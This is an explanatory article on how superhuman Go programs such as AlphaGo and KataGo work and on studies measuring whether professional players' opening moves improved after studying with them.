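# Human Go players after superhuman AI: better play, and wins by exploiting the machine's weaknesses

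## How did computers overtake the best Go players?

Go is a board game for two players, more than 2,500 years old, with full-time professionals in China, Japan and South Korea. For most of the history of artificial intelligence, computers played it worse than any other classic board game, and in the early 2000s the best programs were still no better than a middling amateur. In October 2015 AlphaGo, made by the London company DeepMind, became the first program to beat a professional without a handicap. By May 2017 it had beaten the top-ranked player in the world, and two years later a program stronger than any human was free to download.

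### The rules, in brief

Black and White take turns placing stones on the 361 crossing points of a 19 by 19 grid, with Black going first. Stones never move once placed. A stone's liberties are the empty points directly next to it along the lines, not diagonally. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group and share their liberties. A player captures an opponent's group, removing all its stones from the board, by filling its last liberty.

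A single white stone in the open middle of the board starts with four liberties. Suppose Black has put stones to its left, to its right and below it, so only the point above is empty. If it is Black's turn, Black can capture the white stone by playing there. If it is White's turn, White can play there instead, forming a two-stone group with three liberties, all next to the new stone, and Black has to start surrounding the group again.

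Most rulesets forbid a move that leaves the player's own stones without a liberty, unless the move captures something. This rule makes a group permanently safe if it has two eyes, which are separate empty points that it encloses. Suppose a black group has two eyes and White has filled every liberty on the outside. White would need to fill both eyes to capture the group, but can't play in either one, because the white stone would have no liberty and the other eye would keep the black group on the board. A group with only one eye can be captured, because once its outside liberties are filled, a stone played in the eye captures the group and is therefore legal. When two groups surround each other and neither has two eyes, the one with more liberties usually captures the other, so strong players spend much of a game counting liberties.

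A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Under the rules that most programs train with, each player then scores one point for every intersection their stones occupy and every empty intersection they surround, which is called territory. White also receives komi, compensation for moving second, which is typically 7.5 points so that the game can't end in a draw. Japanese and Korean players count a little differently, but the winner is almost always the same. A more important difference is that people stop when the result is clear and agree which stones are dead, whereas the programs' rules count the board as it stands, so a dead stone still counts until someone captures it.

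Amateur Go ranks run from about 30 kyu for a beginner up to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan to 7 dan. A difference of one amateur rank corresponds to about one handicap stone, which the weaker player, who takes Black, places before play begins. Two handicap stones are worth roughly 18 points. Professionals have a separate scale from 1 to 9 dan, which is much narrower, with perhaps two or three stones between the bottom and the top. Because 9 dan is the highest rank, both ordinary 9-dan players and the best player alive hold it. The strongest amateurs play about as well as some professionals.

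### Why Go was so hard for computers

A chess player has about 35 moves to choose from in an average position, and a Go player about 250. Go games are also longer, around 150 moves against 80, and the number of legal positions is about 2.1 × 10¹⁷⁰. These figures come from a retrospective by the Czech technology site SMARTmania, which also explains why Go positions are harder to evaluate. A chess program can roughly estimate who is ahead by adding up the pieces. In Go every stone has the same value, and the lead depends on which groups will live and which will connect, so programs could not reliably tell whether they were winning.

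Rémi Coulom's Monte Carlo tree search brought the first real progress in 2006. From a given position, the program plays many quick random games and tracks which first moves win most often. Programs using this method could match experienced amateurs and beat top professionals who gave them a four-stone head start. In 2014 Coulom guessed that beating a professional without a head start might take another ten years, but it took about a year and a half.

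### How a program of the AlphaGo kind picks a move

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes AlphaGo's method. AlphaGo keeps the tree search but makes the two hard judgements with neural networks, which are models that learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules. The policy network gives every legal move in a position a probability, so the search can ignore most of the 250 moves. The value network estimates who will win from a position, so the search doesn't have to play each line to the end to evaluate it.

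The search starts from the current position and builds a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time. On each pass, the program follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position it has not yet examined. The networks evaluate that position, and the program adds the result to a running average for every move on the path. Each pass counts as one visit to each of those moves. The program repeats this hundreds or thousands of times, or millions if given enough time.

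What steers each pass is a formula that balances moves that have done well so far against moves that deserve a closer look. KataGo is an open-source program by David Wu, and the one that most players now train with. Its version of the formula, as Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives it, is

$$\mathrm{PUCT}(c) = V(c) + 1.1\,P(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_{c'} N(c')}}{1+N(c)}$$

where $c$ is a candidate move, $V(c)$ is the average result of the search beneath it, $P(c)$ is the policy network's probability for it, and $N(c)$ is the number of visits it has had. The sum counts the visits to all the candidates together. At every step the program follows the candidate with the highest total.

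In an invented example, a position has had 100 visits. Move A has a policy probability of 40%, 79 visits and an average result of 0.10. Its bonus is 0.055, so its total is 0.155. Move B has a probability of 10%, only 10 visits and an average of 0.06. Its bonus is 0.10, so its total is 0.16 and it gets the next visit, even though A has the higher average. A move with a policy probability of one in ten thousand would have a bonus of about 0.001, and the position would need a million visits before that bonus passed 0.1. The search can therefore leave a move almost unexamined if the policy network gives it a very low probability, however good the move is.

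When the program reaches its time or visit limit, it usually plays the move with the most visits. The search also produces an averaged estimate of the chance of winning, which players call the win rate. Because a program can estimate the win rate for any position, including one from a game between two humans, it can be used to grade a human move by comparing the win rate after the program's choice with the win rate after the human's move.

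AlphaGo's networks learned first from 30 million positions in human expert games, then from games the program played against itself (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, 2026). The human games turned out to be unnecessary. AlphaGo Zero, the successor that DeepMind presented in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), started with only the rules. It also replaced AlphaGo's three networks with a single network that has a policy output and a value output (*Learning to Play*, 2026).

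The program trains by repeatedly playing itself, using the full search for both sides. For every position it stores the board, how the search spread its visits over the moves, and who won the game. Training then moves the network's policy output closer to the search's distribution and its value output closer to the actual result. Because the search looks ahead, its choice is usually better than the network's first guess, so the network improves by imitating it. The better network then makes the next round of searching stronger. Almost everything in the finished network therefore comes from positions reached in games between two copies of the same program.

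### The matches

In October 2015 Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional and three-time European champion, played AlphaGo in London. He lost all five official games and won two of five fast unofficial ones. DeepMind did not announce the result until 27 January 2016, when *Nature* published the paper by Silver and colleagues.

Lee Sedol of South Korea was a much stronger opponent, with 18 international titles. After looking through Fan Hui's games, he judged that the program played like a top amateur and predicted that he would crush it. That may have been a fair reading of those games, but DeepMind had five more months to train the program. AlphaGo beat him 4–1 in Seoul in March 2016. One commentator thought its 37th move in the second game was a mistake. According to SMARTmania, the policy network, which had trained on human games, put the chance of a human playing that move at about one in ten thousand,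 but the look-ahead search chose it anyway. Lee's one win came in the fourth game, after he played a 78th move that the program had rated just as improbable.

Around New Year 2017, an account called Master won 60 games in a row against professionals on Asian Go servers. It was a new version of AlphaGo. In May 2017 the same version beat Ke Jie, then the world number one, 3–0 in Wuzhen, China, and DeepMind then withdrew the program from competition. In October DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which after three days of training and 4.9 million games against itself beat the version that had played Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. After forty days of training it beat Master 89–11.

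### Superhuman programs for everyone

DeepMind never released AlphaGo, so players couldn't run it themselves. Other people made programs that players could run, mostly by rebuilding AlphaGo's published methods.

| Available from | Program | What a player could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| February 2017 | Leela, by the Belgian programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto | Play and analyse at home, free, with a program that used deep learning |
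| 25 October 2017 | Leela Zero, also by Pascutto | Run an open copy of the AlphaGo Zero method, with networks that improved month by month |
| December 2017 | DeepMind's AlphaGo teaching tool | Look up the program's win rates for 6,000 openings, but not for positions of one's own |
| 27 February 2019 | KataGo, by David Wu | Analyse any position, in win rate and in points |

Pascutto's Leela Zero learned from scratch, so it was weak when its first public network, a tiny one, appeared in November 2017. Volunteers lent their computers to generate more games, and the network grew over the following years. Wu later found that Leela Zero's newest networks were well ahead of ELF OpenGo, Facebook's copy of the same method. ELF had won all 20 of its games against four top-30 professionals. A study that assumes ordinary players got superhuman analysis in late 2017 is therefore probably some months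 too early. Leela Zero stopped training in February 2021, and its page now links to KataGo.

KataGo's first contribution was to greatly reduce the computing needed for training. ELF needed about 74 years of computing time on a single V100 graphics processor. Wu, who worked at the trading firm Jane Street, surpassed ELF's strength with about 1.4 such years, spread over 19 days on fewer than 30 processors, and published both the code and the trained networks. The margin was modest at first, with KataGo winning 239 of 400 games at equal search. Wu's paper gives only indirect evidence of KataGo's strength against people, which is that it beat ELF, which had beaten professionals. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) report in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that later networks had over 15,000 processor-days of training, against 513 for the first. They estimate that with 4,096 visits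 a move the KataGo of that time was already much stronger than the best human players. In Go, "superhuman" ordinarily means able to beat the best people in normal play, and a superhuman program may still have exploitable errors.

KataGo's second contribution, which matters more to anyone who studies with it, is that it also predicts the final score in points and which side will own each point on the board. Wu added these predictions to speed up learning, since a map of who owned each point shows where the network misjudged the game, while the result alone shows only who won. In Wu's tests, reaching the same strength without them took about 1.65 times as long. The predictions also help human players see their mistakes. When one side's win rate is already 99%, an error that loses ten points may hardly change it, but the predicted score shows the loss at once. KataGo also trained on varying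 komi and board sizes, so it can give sensible estimates in games that don't start level, including handicap games.

AlphaGo ran on 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips when it played Fan Hui. KataGo now runs on a phone, and the 2023 forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* describes it as available on all major Go servers.

Professional Go players made markedly better decisions after programs surpassed the best humans, according to an analysis that used a similar program to rate 5.8 million moves played from 1950 to 2021. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, an American amateur, beat KataGo in 14 of 15 games by exploiting a weakness that another program had found. He played without a computer's help.

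## Did professional players make better moves after AlphaGo?

Professional players made better opening moves after AlphaGo, as measured with a superhuman program. Two research teams found the improvement in three partly overlapping collections of games. It began around 2017, when players first got strong programs to study with. It is less certain how much the improvement helps in a real game and whether it extends past the opening.

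### Grading a human move

Results alone can't show whether professionals as a group have improved, because every game has a winner and a loser, and ratings only compare players with one another. Scientific American's *AI's Victories in Go Inspire Better Human Game Playing* reports that Fan Hui's world ranking rose steeply after his games against AlphaGo. But if every professional had improved by the same amount, the rankings would have stayed the same. A program stronger than all of them can judge games from 1955 and 2020 by the same standard.

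Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, turned this idea into the Decision Quality Index, or DQI. KataGo does the grading, and the index is

$$\mathrm{DQI} = 100 - (W_{\text{program}} - W_{\text{human}})$$

where the two terms are the win rates after KataGo's choice and after the human's move, in per cent and for the player whose turn it is. Suppose KataGo's best move gives Black a 62% chance of winning, and Black instead plays a move that leaves 58.5%. The move gave up 3.5 percentage points, so its DQI is 96.5. A player who finds KataGo's own choice scores 100, even in a losing position.

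Two other studies use the same subtraction. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020) uses the loss itself and calls it the Human-AI Gap, so the move in the example has a gap of 3.5. *How does artificial intelligence improve human decision-making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) puts a minus sign in front of the loss and averages it over a player's opening moves. All three studies therefore report results in percentage points of win rate per move, but they differ in which program grades the moves and how much of each game it grades.

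### Seventy-one years of professional moves

Shin and colleagues graded more than 5.8 million moves from professional games played between 1950 and 2021. They started in 1950 because the modern rules date from that year, according to Scientific American. KataGo simulated 10,000 continuations for each decision, 58 billion in total. These continuations are probably what KataGo calls visits, in which case the search was more than twice as deep as the one Wang and colleagues used when they rated KataGo far above the best humans. Shin's team graded only the first 60 moves of each game, 30 by each player, because its earlier work had found that players learned from AI mainly in those moves.

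A plain average for each year would mix improvement by existing players with the arrival of better ones. Shin and colleagues separated the two with player fixed effects, which give every player a personal baseline, so each year's estimate depends on how far players were above or below their own usual level. Relative to 1950, the yearly estimates are nearly flat for 66 years and climb after 2016 and 2017. *AI makes humans better*, a forum post that relays a press report on the study, puts them between −0.2 and 0.2 before 2016 and at about 0.7 from 2018 to 2021.

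The team also ran a regression on all 5.8 million moves to compare the two periods. An ordinary move scored 0.598 points higher after the arrival of superhuman programs, with a standard error of 0.016. The move that first made a game's sequence different from every earlier game in the record gained another 0.515 points, but a game has at most one such move, so the average gain is about 0.6 points a move.

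The flat stretch before 2016 shows that individual players improved little during their careers, but the professionals of 2015 could still have been better than those of 1950. If each generation had started a little stronger than the last and then stayed at that level, the personal baselines would absorb the whole improvement and the yearly line would still be flat. The evidence for the later rise is stronger on this point because it compares players with their own earlier games.

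### Watching the machine and analysing with it

Free analysis programs arrived about a year and a half after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Shin, Kim and Kim used that gap to study whether the win or the programs helped professionals play better. They graded 1.3 million moves with Leela Zero, taken from 30,995 matches between 357 Korean professionals from January 2014 to March 2020. The average move gave up 3.49 points, but the median was 1.68, because a minority of bad moves pulls the average up.

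Between March 2016 and October 2017, players had little to study beyond AlphaGo's moves in its public matches, its online games as Master, and 50 games against itself that DeepMind released in May 2017. Professionals argued at length about why it made particular moves. After October 2017 they could load their own games into an interface such as Lizzie, which displays Leela Zero's candidate moves, the win rate for each, and the continuation it expects. They could also try a move the program hadn't suggested and see its reply.

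The researchers fitted a regression of the form

$$\Delta_{it} = \alpha_i + \tau_t + \epsilon_{it}$$

where $\Delta_{it}$ is the average gap of player $i$ in month $t$ over the first 50 moves, $\alpha_i$ is the player's baseline, $\tau_t$ is the effect of the month and $\epsilon_{it}$ is the remaining error. The month effects hardly moved after the Lee Sedol match. They fell clearly after October 2017, and kept falling as the tools spread.

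Shin, Kim and Kim conclude that players learn from an AI's reasoning process and not from its moves alone. The timing supports something close to that, but "reasoning" overstates what a list of win rates provides, and Choi and colleagues point out that the programs can't explain why a move is better. A simpler reading is that players needed to use AI to analyze their own positions, which they couldn't do with a fixed set of AlphaGo's games. Some of the delay may also just be the time professionals take to absorb new ideas.

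### A second team's estimate

Choi and colleagues used a May 2020 version of Leela Zero to evaluate the first 30 moves of each of 24,973 major games played by 1,241 professionals from 2015 through 2019. Evaluating these 749,190 moves took about three months of computing. Their regression includes baselines for both the player and the opponent.

Before the original Leela came out in February 2017, professionals lost an average of 2.47 points a move. Afterwards they lost 0.756 points less, an improvement of 30.5%. Errors, which Choi and colleagues define as moves that lower the win rate by 10 points or more, fell by 33.7%, from roughly one per player in every six openings to one in every nine. The biggest single drop in a player's opening shrank by 21.9%, from about 6.5 points to about 5.1.

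Choi and colleagues date superhuman analysis from February 2017, which is probably too early. When they let the improvement vary over time, it was only about 0.2 points in the spring of 2017 and grew by a little over 0.1 each quarter, to about 1.3 points at the end of 2019. This fits Shin, Kim and Kim's finding that the real change came with the later tools. The 0.756 figure averages in the early months, so it understates how much players had improved by the end of 2019.

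| Study | Games | Judge | Moves graded | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shin and colleagues (2023) | Professional games, 1950–2021 | KataGo | First 60 | Gain of about 0.6 points a move |
| Shin, Kim and Kim (2020) | 357 Korean professionals, 2014–2020 | Leela Zero | Whole games | Smaller gap in moves 1–50, little change after that |
| Choi and colleagues (2025) | 1,241 professionals, 2015–2019 | Leela Zero | First 30 | Gain of 0.756 points a move |

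### What 0.6 points a move is worth

A player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so a gain of 0.6 percentage points per move adds up to 18 points of win rate. If only one of two equal players had improved, and the gains simply add up, KataGo's estimate of that player's chance of winning would be about 68% by move 60 instead of 50%.

The gain looks much smaller when measured in territory. *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, by the blogger tuesdaybornwhale, a competitive Go player and critic of the 2023 study, gives figures that allow a rough conversion. On his computer, White's chance of winning from an empty board is 60% with a komi of 7.5 and 44% with a komi of 6.5, so one point of score changes the win rate by 16 percentage points. He estimates that a one-point mistake early in a game often lowers the win rate by 10 to 20 percentage points. On that scale, the whole improvement over 60 moves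 is worth one or two points of territory, far less than a handicap stone.

Between human players, the effect on results is smaller still. Choi and colleagues found that a player whose opening moves were one point better on average won about 2.6 percentage points more often. By the program's estimates, a one-point gain on each of 15 moves should raise the chance of winning by 15 percentage points. Part of the shortfall is probably statistical, since noise in a measure weakens any relationship it shows. But part of it is surely that players make bigger mistakes later, which wipe out a small early lead. At the rate Choi and colleagues found, a professional who made the 0.756-point improvement while his opponents made none would win about two more games in every hundred, though in reality his opponents were studying with the same programs.

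### Who gained most

Younger players improved more than older ones. Choi and colleagues split the professionals at the median age of 27, and the younger half improved by 0.2 to 0.27 points per move more than the older half. When they divided the players into thirds, the youngest third improved most, followed by the middle third. The improvement was largest in games between two young players and smallest in games between two older ones.

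Younger players' share of wins against older opponents also rose, from 53.1% in 2015 and 2016 to 58.5% from 2017 to 2019. Not all of this is due to AI, because a professional in their early twenties may still be getting stronger while one of 45 is probably getting weaker. After adjusting for rank and other factors, Choi and colleagues attribute a rise of 2.4 percentage points to being young once AI programs were available. Better opening moves explain only about a fifth of that rise.

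Stronger and weaker players improved by similar amounts, up to 44.8% among the top tenth and up to 49.3% among the bottom fifth, so the gap between them narrowed slightly. In chess, by contrast, Fabian Gaessler and Henning Piezunka found that early computers helped only players weaker than the machines. Go programs were stronger than all human players, so even the best players could learn from them.

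Weaker professionals don't seem to have copied the programs more, though. *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) found that the strongest tenth of players adopted the programs' most common corner patterns more than the weakest tenth did. The two findings are compatible, because top players were losing less with their old patterns and so had less to gain from switching.

### The judge is also the teacher

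An obvious worry about these numbers is that players study with the same kind of program that grades them. A professional who has spent three years copying KataGo's openings will get good marks from KataGo, even if the copied moves are no better for a human to play. A win rate estimates what would happen if strong programs finished the game. A move that lowers it by two percentage points might still be sensible if it leads to a position the player understands and the opponent doesn't.

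Shin, Kim and Kim checked their program's ratings of moves against the results of real games. Over the first 150 moves of each game, the eventual winners gave up an average of 3.43 points a move and the losers 3.88. The difference is tiny for one move, about 8% of the typical spread between moves (Cohen's *d* = 0.084), but each player makes 75 moves in that stretch, so it adds up to about 34 points. The winners beat other people, so the program's way of rating moves alone can't have produced this result. The researchers had to leave out later moves because the program scored by Chinese rules and the games followed others, which distorts its estimates near the end.

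The same researchers also examined a match in which they knew a player had used a program. A 13-year-old professional cheated in an online tournament match in September 2020 and confessed two months later. The average gap over her first 50 moves in that match was 1.02, compared with 2.35 in her 51 other professional games. This confirms that the measure detects a program's moves, but it doesn't show whether those moves are good ones for a human.

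The difference between winners and losers is therefore the best remaining evidence that the programs rate moves accurately. But much of that difference probably comes from blunders in the fighting after the opening, where nobody doubts that KataGo or Leela Zero evaluates moves better than a human. The gains since 2017 are in the opening, where several moves are often almost equally good, and there the link to results is weaker, at 2.6 percentage points. Still, higher-rated opening moves do go with winning, which would be surprising if the programs were only giving higher ratings to moves that imitate their own.

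Evaluating moves with both KataGo and Leela Zero is a weaker check than using two independent programs, because they learned by the same method and could share the same biases. KataGo also badly misevaluates some rare positions, but these involve large ring-shaped groups, which hardly ever appear within 60 moves. For ordinary openings, the programs are the best available way to judge moves, better than the old human consensus. The improvement seems real, but its exact size is less certain.

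### No professional was left untouched

Nobody could run a clean experiment that gave programs to some professionals and kept them from others, because the programs were free and everyone had a reason to use them. Choi and colleagues say they have no clean control group and no data on who used a program or how much.

Shin, Kim and Kim compared professionals who were serving in the South Korean military when the analysis programs came out, and had no access to them for at least six months, with professionals who weren't serving. South Korean men have to serve for 18 to 24 months before they turn 29, and professionals in the army can play at most about one tournament match a month and have little chance to study with a computer. The serving players showed no improvement. After October 2017, the other players' gap shrank by 0.278 points more than theirs, with a standard error of 0.094.

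Military service could also have made players' moves worse for reasons unrelated to AI, such as lack of practice. To check this, the researchers looked at players who served in 2015, before AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol, and found no significant effect. But the estimate was 0.081 with a standard error of 0.090, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.26, and some of the 0.278 could still be due to these other reasons.

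The same comparison can't really show that watching AlphaGo was useless. In the months between the Lee Sedol match and the arrival of the analysis tools, players outside the army had an estimated advantage of 0.076, with a standard error of 0.133. That estimate is consistent with anything from no learning to as much learning as came later.

Choi and colleagues compared players by age and by country. The move quality of younger and older players followed parallel trends in 2015 and 2016, and younger players improved more only after the programs arrived. Players in China and South Korea also improved more than players in Japan, where professionals adopted the programs more slowly and AlphaGo had played no match. Because older players and Japanese players used the programs too, the researchers treat these differences as lower bounds on the effect of AI. This holds only if nothing else favoured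 younger, Chinese or South Korean players in the same years.

The researchers also checked whether any practice partner would have improved professionals' play. The 2015 release of Rémi Coulom's program Crazy Stone was far below professional level, with a rating of just under 2,000 points against about 3,800 for the best humans. Professionals' moves did not improve after it came out.

The improvement began when the programs arrived, was larger where players used them more, and was missing among the soldiers who could hardly use them. None of these comparisons would be convincing alone, but together they are hard to explain by any other cause.

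### Other things that changed

Other changes in professional Go during these years could also have affected the measured quality of moves. A change in the mix of players is the easiest to account for. A wave of strong teenagers would raise the average even if no individual player improved, but comparing each player with their own baseline removes this effect. Choi and colleagues still found the improvement when they included baselines for opponents as well.

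Online play became common in official tournaments during the pandemic, which made cheating easier, and cheating would raise the average quality of moves. But Choi and colleagues' data end at the close of 2019, and Shin, Kim and Kim's end in March 2020, so online tournaments during the pandemic can't explain their findings. The 2023 study includes 2020 and 2021, but the rise it found was already present in 2018.

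Time limits are harder to rule out as a cause of the improvement. None of the three studies controls for how long players had to think, and a shift towards shorter or longer games would change the quality of the moves. Faster games should have made the moves worse and hidden some of the improvement. In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi and colleagues report that after the programs arrived, professionals spent less time on standard corner patterns and more on the later stages of the game. The better openings therefore didn't come from longer thought at the board.

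### Past the opening

The improvement seems to fade quickly after the opening. Shin, Kim and Kim graded whole games and saw the gap shrink in moves 1 to 50, but for moves 51 to 140 the curves from before and after the programs appeared coincide. The 2023 study by Shin and colleagues stops at move 60 and reports gains up to move 50.

Choi and colleagues still find an extra gain for younger players when they average over the first 180 moves, but most of it comes from the opening. The extra gain averages 0.203 points a move over the first 30 moves and 0.050 over the first 180. If the whole extra gain had come in the first 30 moves, the average over 180 would still be 0.034. The remaining difference amounts to about 0.02 points a move after move 30.

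tuesdaybornwhale's main point is that the first 60 moves almost never decide a professional game, which lasts about 240 moves if nobody resigns. He says he makes no more than five to ten real decisions before move 60 and plays the rest from corner patterns he knows by heart. He thinks professionals have memorised the programs' openings but are no better in the part of the game that matters. Shin and colleagues tested the memorisation explanation in several ways and concluded that it could not fully account for the improvement, but he finds none of the tests convincing.

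His other objection is that the index exaggerates the importance of early mistakes. One point of score can swing the win rate early on, when a game is close, but mistakes hardly change it once the game is lopsided. This partly weakens his own argument, because the index must then also understate later mistakes, and therefore any improvement in avoiding them. A professional who used to lose four points of territory in the endgame and now loses two might get the same index value in both cases.

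This can't be the whole explanation, because by the program's estimate professionals' moves fall furthest short in the middle of the game, so the measure can detect weaker moves at that stage. Shin, Kim and Kim suggest that middle-game positions may be too complex, and vary too much between games, for players to apply lessons from one to another. Choi and colleagues offer a related reason. They argue that a program's verdict adds most early in the game, when a player has the most moves to choose from and is least able to calculate their consequences.

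The evidence that professionals improved is good for roughly the first 50 moves and weak for the rest of the game. Later moves may also have improved, but the middle-game curves of Shin, Kim and Kim suggest that any gain there was small. Grading moves by KataGo's predicted score would help to settle this, but none of the three studies did so.

### After 2021

The longest published series of move-quality measurements ends in 2021, and no one appears to have extended it with the same method. The closest study is *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026), which covers professional games from 1980 to 2026. It measures how strongly stones on different parts of the board depend on one another, and compares human games with games KataGo plays at various search depths. Since AI arrived, professionals have maintained positions in which the stones depend more on one another,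 closer to those in the programs' own games.

This finding is about style and can't be converted into DQI points. In the same research, tension on the board falls as human players' rank rises, because beginners get caught up in local skirmishes while stronger players use the whole board efficiently. More tension is therefore not in itself a sign of better play. The longer record does suggest that the programs' influence on how professionals play has lasted. Anyone with the game records and a copy of KataGo could check whether professionals in 2026 give up less per move than they did in 2021.

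## Did players learn new ideas or copy the machine's moves?

Players probably did both. Professionals did more than reproduce whole openings from a program, because their moves also improved in positions that no earlier game had reached. But much of the improvement could come from memorized short corner sequences, and the game records can't show whether players understand the ideas behind them. The most direct test of such understanding is a small experiment with chess grandmasters.

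Copying a move is different from learning the idea behind it, as one game in Google DeepMind's (2017) commentary on AlphaGo shows. AlphaGo, playing Black, placed six stones along the second line from the edge. Most players would have rejected these moves at once, because they gained only 4 points of territory and gave White strength and influence. AlphaGo rated them as worthwhile because they kept White's stones separated. Understanding that reason could help a player in many other games, whereas memorising the six moves would hardly ever help, because the position won't come up again. The commentary also describes the early 3-3 invasion, in which a player enters a corner at the point three lines from each edge. That move is much easier to copy, because similar corners come up all the time.

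### The Novelty Index

Shin and colleagues, who graded 71 years of professional moves, also measured how early each game's sequence of moves became different from every earlier game in their database. Their Novelty Index is 60, the number of moves they examined in each game, minus the number of the move that made the sequence new. A game whose tenth move made the sequence new scores 50, and one whose sixth move did so scores 54.

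The index should fall gradually over time, because every game adds to the record and later players have to play further into a game before they leave it. Shin and colleagues found this decline in the earlier decades, and then a sharp rise after 2016 and 2017. Professionals were leaving known sequences sooner, even though there were more of them to follow. A second measure of novelty also rose.

In any period, games soon differ from all earlier recorded games. More than half of the novel moves came before move 10, and 99% of games were new by move 21. The Go software maker SmartGo ran a similar count around the time of AlphaGo's match with Ke Jie and found that half of all games were unique by move 11 or 12. Its figure is probably slightly later because it compared each game with the whole collection, including later games.

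The index shows when a game became new but not why. A brilliant invention, a bad move that nobody had tried before, and a familiar corner pattern in an unfamiliar combination all count the same.

### New moves improved more than other moves

Shin and colleagues connected novelty with quality in the regression that produced the gain of 0.6 points a move. It covers the DQI of 5,857,513 moves:

$$\mathrm{DQI} = \beta_1\,\mathrm{After} + \beta_2\,\mathrm{Novel} + \beta_3\,(\mathrm{After}\times\mathrm{Novel}) + \text{player and move-number effects} + \epsilon$$

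"After" is 1 for moves played after superhuman programs arrived and 0 for earlier ones. "Novel" is 1 for the move that first made a game's sequence new. The third term, the interaction, measures how much more novel moves improved than other moves. The estimates were $\beta_1 = 0.598$, $\beta_2 = -0.608$ and $\beta_3 = 0.515$, with standard errors between 0.012 and 0.022. Adding a separate effect for each month left the interaction at 0.515.

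Adding the coefficients gives the quality of each kind of move relative to an ordinary move before the programs:

| | Before the programs | After the programs | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary move | 0 | 0.598 | 0.598 |
| First new move of a game | −0.608 | 0.505 | 1.113 |

Before superhuman programs, the move at which a game departed from earlier recorded games was on average about 0.6 points of win rate worse than an ordinary move. Afterwards, these new moves improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60, which left new moves about 0.09 points worse than the rest.

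### Did novelty cause the improvement?

*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* is a more confident title than the regression supports. In the paper, Shin and colleagues write that the programs "may have" prompted players to explore, which "may have" improved their decisions. They also list both links as open questions.

The new moves themselves account for very little of the gain. If one of a game's first 60 moves is new and improves by 1.113 points while the other 59 improve by 0.598 each, the total gain is about 36.4 points, and the new move accounts for 3% of it. Novelty could therefore explain the improvement only if playing a new move early also made the following moves better. The regression doesn't test this, because it doesn't compare games where the new move came early with games where it came late.

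Even a strong link between novelty and quality could arise because studying with a program increases both. A professional who studies this way sees better moves, some of which are missing from the human record. The program could also have worked as a filter. Before 2017, a player with a new idea had to judge it alone and test it against an opponent. Afterwards, the player could check it at home and drop it if the program's estimated win rate fell. Players' new moves could have improved this way even if the players were no more inventive than before.

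Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024), in *Computers and chess masters*, take the same results as a sign that the programs helped players devise unexplored strategies and so play better. They also cite the comparison with Korean professionals in military service, but that comparison concerns access to the programs and doesn't show whether new strategies were the reason players improved.

### Five tests of memorisation

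Players might have memorised the programs' moves without understanding them. Shin and colleagues ran five tests of this possibility, three on the quality of moves and two on their novelty.

The researchers first removed the moves that matched KataGo's own choice, about 40% of the total. The remaining moves still showed a clear rise in quality after 2016, so the improvement can't come only from players copying KataGo's top choice. But players might have memorised many of the remaining moves too. Professionals had studied with Leela Zero and several versions of KataGo, which don't always agree, and the programs list several candidate moves for each position. A player who remembered the second candidate would count as having found the move independently.

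The team then looked at later moves, splitting the first 60 into six blocks of ten. Since 99% of games are new by move 21, a player at move 30 is almost certainly facing a board no professional has seen, and can't have memorised the best move for it. Move quality rose in moves 21 to 50 as well as in the first 20, which is strong evidence against the idea that players memorised long whole-board sequences.

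A new whole-board position is weak evidence against memorised corner patterns, the explanation that tuesdaybornwhale, the blogger who criticised the study, favours. A standard pattern takes about eight moves in one corner, so patterns in all four corners take about 32 moves, more than half of the 60 that the study graded. A player can start a memorised pattern in the third corner at move 25, even when the whole-board position is new. Choosing the right pattern for the surrounding stones still takes judgement, but the moves in it come from memory.

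The third test graded replies to an opponent's first departure from KataGo's choices. If both players were following a memorised line and one left it, the other would have to work out a reply alone. These replies improved too. But a departure from KataGo's choice can be an ordinary move. In the researchers' example, Black and White take one corner each, Black takes a third corner when KataGo would have played elsewhere, and the test grades White's reply in the last corner. All four are common opening moves, and White could easily have prepared for them. Players could also have explored such departures with the analysis tools and memorised the answers.

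The fourth test used the Novelty Index again but kept only games in which the first new move differed from KataGo's choice. The index still rose, so copying the program's new moves wasn't the only reason players departed from earlier games sooner. But memorising a program's opening can also lead to novelty indirectly. Suppose a new opening from a program has appeared in three professional games, and a fourth player follows it for seven moves. Few games have followed that line, so almost any eighth move not played in those three games will be new.

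For the last test, the team had a program play against itself and added 600,000 of its moves to the record, dated just before superhuman programs arrived. Any sequence that players had copied from those games would then no longer count as new. The rise in novelty hardly changed. But at 60 moves per game, the added moves came from only about 10,000 games, a small part of what thousands of people could see while studying with a program. Professionals also mostly explore their own positions, which may never come up when a program plays itself.

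Together the tests make it very unlikely that professionals were only repeating the programs' openings from memory. They don't rule out that players memorised corner patterns, the programs' second choices or replies to common deviations. Such memorisation would also fit the earlier finding that the gains fade after about move 50, when the corners are mostly settled. A player who had learned general principles from a program should, in theory, also have improved in the middle of the game, though those positions are harder to learn from.

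### Corner patterns converged

The strongest evidence for copying comes from corner patterns. In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi and colleagues examined the first eight alternating moves in the first corner where the players fought, using professional games from 2003 to 2021. The five most popular patterns of the earlier years quickly fell out of use after February 2017, and four of the five most popular later patterns had been rare before. The most popular later pattern rose from practically 0% of games to 18.7%.

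The choice of patterns also narrowed. The four most common patterns made up between 8% and 13% of the total for 15 years, and then their share rose to 37%. Choi and colleagues also measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all the patterns' shares, which rose from about 0.005 to 0.05. That is like going from 200 equally popular patterns to 20.

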